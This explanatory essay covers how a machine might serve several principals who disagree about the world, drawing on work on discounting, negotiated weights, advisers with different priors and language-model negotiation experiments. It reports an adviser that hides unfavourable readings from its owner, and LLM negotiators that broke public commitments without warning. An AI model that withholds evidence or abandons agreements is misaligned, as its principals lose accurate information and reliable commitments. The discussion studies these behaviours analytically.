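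Pitis proves that no reward function based only on the current state and action can solve this problem in general. He assumes that the combined preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice, remain consistent over time, and are indifferent between two options whenever every individual objective is. He solves the problem by multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work immediately is then worth 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. The reward now depends on the past, but the agent only has to store one extra number for each objective. With those numbers added to the state, ordinary planning methods work again.

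This rule resembles the rule for beliefs. In both cases the machine multiplies each principal's weight by some number after each step, and if it resets the weights instead, it may abandon a good plan. A robot that went back to equal weights after finding the ford blocked would be ignoring evidence, and would mistakenly try the ford again the next day. With discounting, though, Bob loses his influence just because he is impatient, since the passing of five steps is no evidence that Alice's way of discounting is better than his.

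The shift would be ordinary learning if the discount factors were beliefs about the risk of losing a reward, as they can be for a single agent. Suppose 0.9 and 0.5 were Alice's and Bob's estimates of the chance that a promised reward survives each step. If the reward were still available after five steps, that evidence would favour Alice's estimate by about 19 to 1, and the correct posterior probability for her model would be 0.95.

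Otherwise, the case for the rule is that Bob agreed to it. At the start he cared very little about step 5, so he lost almost nothing by giving up influence over it. But he may care a great deal when step 5 arrives. Pitis similarly argues that later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. He proposes "historical discounting", which moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values after each step.

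To apply this to Alice and Bob, we need a discount factor for the pair, which Pitis's theorem doesn't specify. Suppose it is 0.9 and the pull is one tenth. Bob's weight at step 5 is then 0.18 instead of 0.05, and waiting is still worth 1.03, so the machine keeps to its plan. At step 2, where waiting was better by less than 1 per cent under the plan, the machine now takes the 1 instead. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for leaving Bob with some influence.

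### Who sets the weights

Pareto optimality doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that ignores one principal completely can be Pareto optimal.

When the principals have the same utility, the weights are the probabilities that each model is right. Alice and Bob could set them by looking at who has been right about rivers before. The weights don't have to be very precise, because any starting weight for Alice between about 0.26 and 0.78 leads to the same policy of trying the ford and learning from the result. If the robot keeps crossing, the starting weights matter less and less as evidence accumulates.

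When the principals have different utilities or discount factors, they have to negotiate the weights, because no track record can show what the weights should be. The result will depend partly on what each principal could get without an agreement. These fallback options matter even in the river example. By Bob's model, the learning policy is worth 7.4 and the bridge is worth 10. If he could get the parcels carried over the bridge some other way while giving up less than 2.6 of that value, he would have no reason to accept the learning policy. Critch lists fallback options among the problems that a full theory of negotiation still has to solve.

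### When neither model is right

The mixture contains only the principals' models, and both could be wrong. Suppose the ford is actually passable 60 per cent of the time, and the robot can check it every day. The ford is then worth 6 and the bridge 5, so the ford is the better choice. But over ten days on which the ford is passable six times, Bob's model gives the results about 3.3 times the probability that Alice's does. After a few months, the robot will be almost certain that Bob is right and will use the bridge. It will have learned which model is less wrong, but it would have made better decisions if it had kept its initial equal weights.

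If the principals share a utility, the obvious remedy is to add more models. A model with a probability of 0.6 would outpredict Bob's by about 7 to 1 over the same ten days. But the robot might then follow a policy that both owners think is worse than some alternative. If the principals have different utilities, adding a model is harder, because it isn't clear whose utility should gain weight when a model that belongs to neither predicts well.

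The machine may also know more than its principals. If it knew that the cake was equally likely to look red or green, it would value the bet at 15 for each of them, and sharing at 20. Pitis objects to the bargaining approach for this reason, and suggests trying to get everyone to use the same probabilities. A machine could also judge both principals' utilities by its own probabilities. That would be better for Alice and Bob if the machine were right, but because each expects 27 from the bet, they wouldn't choose such a machine unless they already trusted it more than themselves.

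### Whether the principals tell the truth

All of this assumes that the machine knows the principals' real models. A principal may have a reason to misreport their model to get the action they prefer, even when both principals want the same outcome. Suppose the robot has only one delivery to make. If Bob honestly reports a probability of 0.3, the robot uses the ford, which Bob thinks is worth 3. If he reports 0.05 instead, the average falls to 0.475, the robot values the ford at 4.75, and it takes the bridge. Bob thinks the lie has gained him 2 points.

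Over two days, Bob gains nothing by lying. The robot would try the ford on the first day even if he reported a probability of 0, because what it learned would be useful on the second day. Lying would also reduce his influence if the ford turned out to be passable, since his weight would fall to 0.05 instead of 0.25. So repeated decisions discourage exaggeration, at least when the machine collects the evidence that would expose it.

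A misreported discount factor is harder to detect, because no observation can contradict it. If Bob claimed to discount by 0.9, he would keep half of the weight at every step. But the machine would plan as if he were as patient as Alice, so he couldn't use that influence to get what he wants.

Critch also expects principals to exaggerate their fallback options to get a higher starting weight, and he leaves designing a method that rewards honesty to future work. He suggests that machines should probably learn people's beliefs rather than rely on people to write them down. This would bring back the difficulties of inferring a model from behaviour, and people might still mislead the machine. For example, Bob could always take the bridge if he knew that the robot was watching.

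## How disagreement differs from conflicting goals

Alice and Bob disagree about the river, but both want the parcels to arrive quickly. If Bob preferred the bridge because he collected its tolls, their goals would conflict. The argument might sound much the same, but better information about the ford wouldn't end it.

The distinction is hard to state formally. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player stochastic game with separate reward functions can be rewritten, in polynomial time and space, as a multi-view decision process, where only the transition probabilities differ. So every conflict of goals between two players has a counterpart that is formally a disagreement.

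### A prisoner's dilemma with a shared goal

The prisoner's dilemma is an example of conflicting goals. Carol and Dan each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player earns a higher reward by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.2, although both would prefer 0.6.

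Now suppose Carol and Dan have the same reward function. Each gets 1 if a lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. They disagree only about what makes the lamp light.

| Carol's move | Dan's move | Carol's probability that the lamp lights | Dan's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 1 |
| defect | cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| defect | defect | 0.2 | 0.2 |

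Each player's expected reward equals their payoff in the original game, so both still defect. Someone who watched only their moves couldn't tell whether the players had conflicting goals or had the same goal but different beliefs about the lamp. This is another case in which an agent's model can't be identified from its behaviour alone.

The same method works for longer games. After every step, the lamp may light, and each player believes the probability of this equals their own reward for that step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the game stays the same, and the number of states only doubles. But the players can now see the lamp and make later moves depend on it, as the robot did with the colour of the cake, so the match with the original game is exact only for policies that ignore the lamp.

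A reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues said the differing views result in "an effectively general-sum game", meaning one in which the players' interests can diverge. The researchers' own wording also mixes disagreement and conflicting goals. They present their framework as a model of "value-alignment problems", although both agents have the same reward function. In the abstract of their earlier preprint, they name "misaligned reward models" as one possible source of a disagreement about the world.

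### Testing for a shared goal

You can tell the two games apart by showing both players a complete record of what happened and asking how good it was. In the lamp game, Carol and Dan both prefer any record in which the lamp lit. In the ordinary dilemma, a record in which only Carol defected is the best for Carol and the worst for Dan.

The record has to include everything that either player cares about. If it listed only the moves, the lamp players would rank the records exactly as the rivals do, because each would infer the lamp's state from their own theory. This requirement makes the test hard to apply to disputes about distant effects. Two politicians may both want their country to be prosperous in fifty years, but no record of those years exists yet to show them.

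In the opposite case, agents share a model of the world but not a reward function. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study agents that collect fruit, where one may be rewarded for apples and another for oranges. The best way to collect an apple is the same for all of them, so the learning agent can pick up this skill by imitating others and learn separately which fruit to go for. By contrast, Carol couldn't learn how to light the lamp by imitating Dan, because she thinks his method doesn't work.

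Different goals don't always lead to a dispute, either. In another game, two agents have to reach the same corner of a grid to get that corner's reward. Each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others, while the centre is worth 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. If no corner is worth anything to both agents, the learning agent should go to the centre.

The two versions of the dilemma also differ in whether evidence can refute a player's beliefs. Carol expects the lamp to light every time she alone defects, and Dan expects it never to light in that case, so a single such round would refute one of them. If the lamp lit in half of such rounds, that would refute both. If they each allowed a 1 per cent chance of the opposite result, one round would favour one theory by 99 to 1. In the ordinary dilemma, the players already know all the payoffs, so they have no disputed beliefs about them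 to test.

But the lamp players may never get this evidence. Both defect, and both expect the lamp to light 20 per cent of the time when they do. If they are right, everything they see fits both theories. The driver who always leaves the fast lane has the same problem. So a dispute that has lasted for years could still be about facts if nobody has tried the action that would settle it.

When no evidence is available, we can ask what each player would do if they learned that the other's model was right. If Carol learned that Dan was right about the lamp, she would cooperate and want him to defect, which is what he wants too. The walker who prefers the bridge would take the ford if they learned that it had a 0.9 chance of being passable. In the ordinary dilemma, Carol already accepts Dan's account of the payoffs and defects anyway.

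This is probably the most useful test, but one answer doesn't prove that two people share a goal. If Alice thought the bridge had collapsed and Bob the toll collector learned that she was right, he would choose the ford too, even if his goal differed from hers. We would have to ask about several situations, including some in which their suspected goals would lead them to act differently.

The answer also matters for a machine acting for both Carol and Dan. It could learn which of them was right about the lamp, but in the ordinary dilemma they would need to negotiate how much weight it gives each of them.

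### An adviser with a different opinion

People who share a goal should also expect to gain by informing each other. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two agents have different priors, each expects better evidence, on average, to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior.

Suppose one walker thinks the ford is passable today with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4. They can test the current with a method that is right 80 per cent of the time. A good result would raise the doubtful walker's probability to 0.73, and a bad one would lower it to 0.14. The confident walker expects a good result with probability 0.74, and so expects the test to raise the doubtful walker's probability to about 0.58 on average. The doubtful walker expects the same test to lower the confident walker's probability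 to about 0.82 on average. Both want the test because each expects it to bring the other closer to their own view.

People with the same goal may still withhold information from each other. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision maker who relies on an adviser with the same preferences but a different prior. A greater difference of opinion gives the adviser more reason to gather information, but the adviser also reveals less of it.

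In a made-up example, an owner has to choose a setting for a machine and loses the square of the distance between that setting and the right one. An adviser cares about the same loss. The owner's best guess at the right setting is 0 and the adviser's is 2, and each thinks the error in their own guess has a variance of 1. The adviser can try to take a reading of the right setting, which also has an error variance of 1. After seeing a reading, each would move their guess halfway towards it.

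Without a reading, the owner chooses 0, and the adviser expects a loss of 2² + 1 = 5, where the 1 comes from the adviser's own uncertainty. If they both see a reading, their preferred settings will be 1 apart and the remaining variance will be 0.5, so the adviser expects a loss of 1² + 0.5 = 1.5. The reading therefore reduces this adviser's expected loss by 3.5, compared with 0.5 for an adviser who shared the owner's guess. The other 3 comes from bringing the owner closer to the adviser's view, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive.

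But suppose the reading is −1. The adviser then thinks the right setting is 0.5. The owner will choose −0.5 if the adviser reports the reading, and will stay at 0 if the adviser says nothing. Since 0 is closer to 0.5, the adviser keeps quiet and sincerely believes that this helps the owner. The same reasoning applies to every reading between −4 and 0. Below −4, even this adviser thinks the owner should choose a much lower setting, so it reports the reading.

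An owner who understands this will suspect that a silent adviser is hiding a low reading, and will choose a setting below 0. If the adviser is silent because there was no reading, this moves the owner further from what the adviser thinks is right. So the adviser has another reason to try for a reading, which Che and Kartik call the motive to avoid prejudice.

*Opinions as Incentives* (2009), a summary of the work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains why an adviser with a slightly different opinion is better than one who fully agrees. Such an adviser withholds very little, and the gain from extra effort is large by comparison. If the adviser's guess in the example is 0.2 instead of 2, a reading is worth 0.53 to the adviser even with full disclosure, compared with 0.5 for one who agrees with the owner. If the chance of getting a reading rose in proportion, from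 50 to 53 per cent, the owner would gain 0.015. This adviser hides only readings between −0.4 and 0, which would hardly have changed the owner's choice, and the owner loses less than 0.001 as a result.

The owner has to keep control of the decision to get this benefit, because an adviser who could choose the setting would have nobody to persuade. Shen (2025) also finds that a difference in beliefs makes people report less truthfully, partly because it gives them a reason to second-guess what the principal believes.

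So withholding evidence doesn't prove that someone has a different goal. A better test is whether they would withhold conclusive evidence. If the reading had no error, the owner and adviser would both accept it completely, and the adviser would have no reason to hide anything. Bob the toll collector might still hide proof that the ford was passable. At the lamp, Carol and Dan should both welcome a demonstration of what happens when only she defects, because each is sure what it would show.

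### Differences in criteria

Two agents with the same reward function can still fail some of these tests if they have different optimality criteria. The table shows that a single list of tests doesn't classify every dispute as either a disagreement or a conflict of goals.

| What differs | Do they rank complete records alike? | Could evidence end the dispute? | Would they accept the other's choice if the other's model were right? |
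|---|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities | yes | yes, if someone collects it | yes |
| Attitude to risk | yes | only by removing the risk | no |
| Discounting | no | no | no |
| Choice between equally good plans | yes | a message would be enough | yes |
| Idea of a fair compromise | no | no | no |

Attitudes to risk affect only how agents compare gambles. The cautious player in the tiger game and the bolder one disagree about whether to open the door, but would rank the possible outcomes the same way. Hearing more growls could end their dispute by making them almost certain where the tiger is, but it wouldn't change how either feels about a given risk. Two people who agree that a road has a 5 per cent risk of an accident, but disagree about whether to take it, can't settle their dispute this way because they have no further evidence to wait for.

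A difference in discounting is closer to a conflict of goals. One step from the doughnut shop, the passenger and the car would rank the two possible trips differently even if they had complete records of both. This counts as a disagreement only because the definition keeps the reward function separate from the criterion. If we multiplied each reward by its discount weight and called the result the agent's reward function, the same dispute would be a conflict of goals. Whichever we call it, evidence won't settle the dispute unless the discounting reflects a belief about danger.

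### Equally good plans and fair compromises

Agents can also fail to work together when they have no disagreement at all. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare three versions of a game in which two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. Otherwise, their payoffs are:

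| Both choose | Pure coordination | Symmetric bargaining | Asymmetric bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Stravinsky | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

In a pure coordination game, the players may still end up at different concerts, which is called miscoordination. Each thinks the other's plan is as good as their own and would have followed it if they had known. In terms of task models, they agree about the world and the payoffs, but at least one has wrongly predicted what the other will do. A message, if it arrives, or a habit of always choosing Bach would solve the problem.

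In symmetric bargaining, the players' goals conflict because they want different concerts, but they have an obvious compromise. They can toss a coin that both can see, which gives each of them an average payoff of 2.5.

The asymmetric version has no such obvious answer. Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their average payoffs. The total, the lower payoff and the product are each a welfare function, a way to judge an outcome for the players together. Stastny and colleagues define normative disagreement as a situation in which people have separately trained their agents on incompatible welfare functions.

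Requiring a welfare function to be impartial rules out some proposals. Suppose one concert gave the players 15 and 10, and the other gave them 1 and 11. The second player might argue for the second concert. But an impartial rule treats 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both players do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1. In the asymmetric game above, impartiality doesn't exclude any of the three rules.

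Stastny and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning and then paired agents from separate training runs. In games with one clear way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs typically still cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, pairs that used the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that used different ones did much worse. In a more complex game where the agents collected coins, some agents treated the other's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

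The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different function, it picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only real cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But flexible agents can be exploited. An agent that accepts either the highest total or a more equal split will end up with the equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else.

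In this dispute, both agents want some agreement but lack a shared rule for choosing one, so they are not simply each trying to get more. The dispute also differs from a disagreement about the river, because the agents know each other's rewards and have the same correct model of the game. Stastny and colleagues leave disagreements about beliefs or world models to future work, but real negotiations often include both kinds of dispute. Countries negotiating over climate policy, for example, may differ over how to share the costs and how large the costs will be.

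### Negotiations between language models

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tried to separate differences in task models from differences in preferences in conversations between language models. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects, such as one that turns 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. Each agent sends up to five messages, and then both buy resources at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing. Each game has four rounds.

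The main experiment covered 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could find the best joint plan on its own when it had full information.

Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled each round. Its instructions were to apply the label "misaligned mental models" if the agents' proposals or actions revealed incompatible assumptions about the rules, the resources or each other's needs, and the agents hadn't resolved the mismatch by the end of the round. For example, one agent might plan to take all ten units of a resource because it thinks its partner needs none, when the partner needs six. The instructions exclude "ordinary preference conflict", in which the agents have the same model of the task but want the same scarce resources.

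Yao and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with human annotations of 40 rounds and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. The human annotators marked 40 per cent of these rounds as misaligned, and Gemini marked 37.5 per cent. These figures imply that Gemini and the annotators agreed on 31 of the 40 rounds, including 11 of the 15 that Gemini marked as misaligned. The labels are reliable enough for comparing groups of rounds, but not for judging a single round.

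The table gives the share of rounds with this label and the share with a second label, which marks agents that broke a public commitment without warning. A round could have both labels.

| Label | All rounds | Best joint result | Worse result, within supply | Over the supply limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 21.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% |
| Abandoned agreement | 17.1% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% |

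The agents' models often differed harmlessly, since 17 per cent of rounds with the best joint result still had the label. Preference conflict has no row because Yao and colleagues didn't count it and used it only as a reason to withhold a label.

The experimenters chose projects to control how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the most competitive games, the best joint score was half of what the two agents could have earned separately, and the agents asked for too much in 24.7 per cent of rounds. In fully compatible games, both agents could earn their individual maximum, so conflicting goals can't explain why they still asked for too much in 6.9 per cent of rounds.

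In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues told Qwen and GPT-5 mini all about each other's projects before they talked. The share of rounds with misaligned mental models fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent. This suggests most mismatches came from missing information, although it would be hard for agents to reveal false assumptions about projects they had just read about.

The pair's joint score also rose, from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the maximum. In the competitive games where the agents kept the same partner, it rose from 78.1 to 89.0 per cent. So agents with conflicting goals can also gain by informing each other, which is another reason not to treat openness as proof of a shared goal.

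But the share of rounds with the best joint result didn't improve: it went from 52.9 to 50.0 per cent overall. Abandoned agreements were almost as common as before, and the agents became more likely to repeat an earlier plan when a better one was available. In the fully compatible games, where the agents' goals didn't conflict and they knew each other's projects, they found the best joint result in only 64.4 per cent of rounds.
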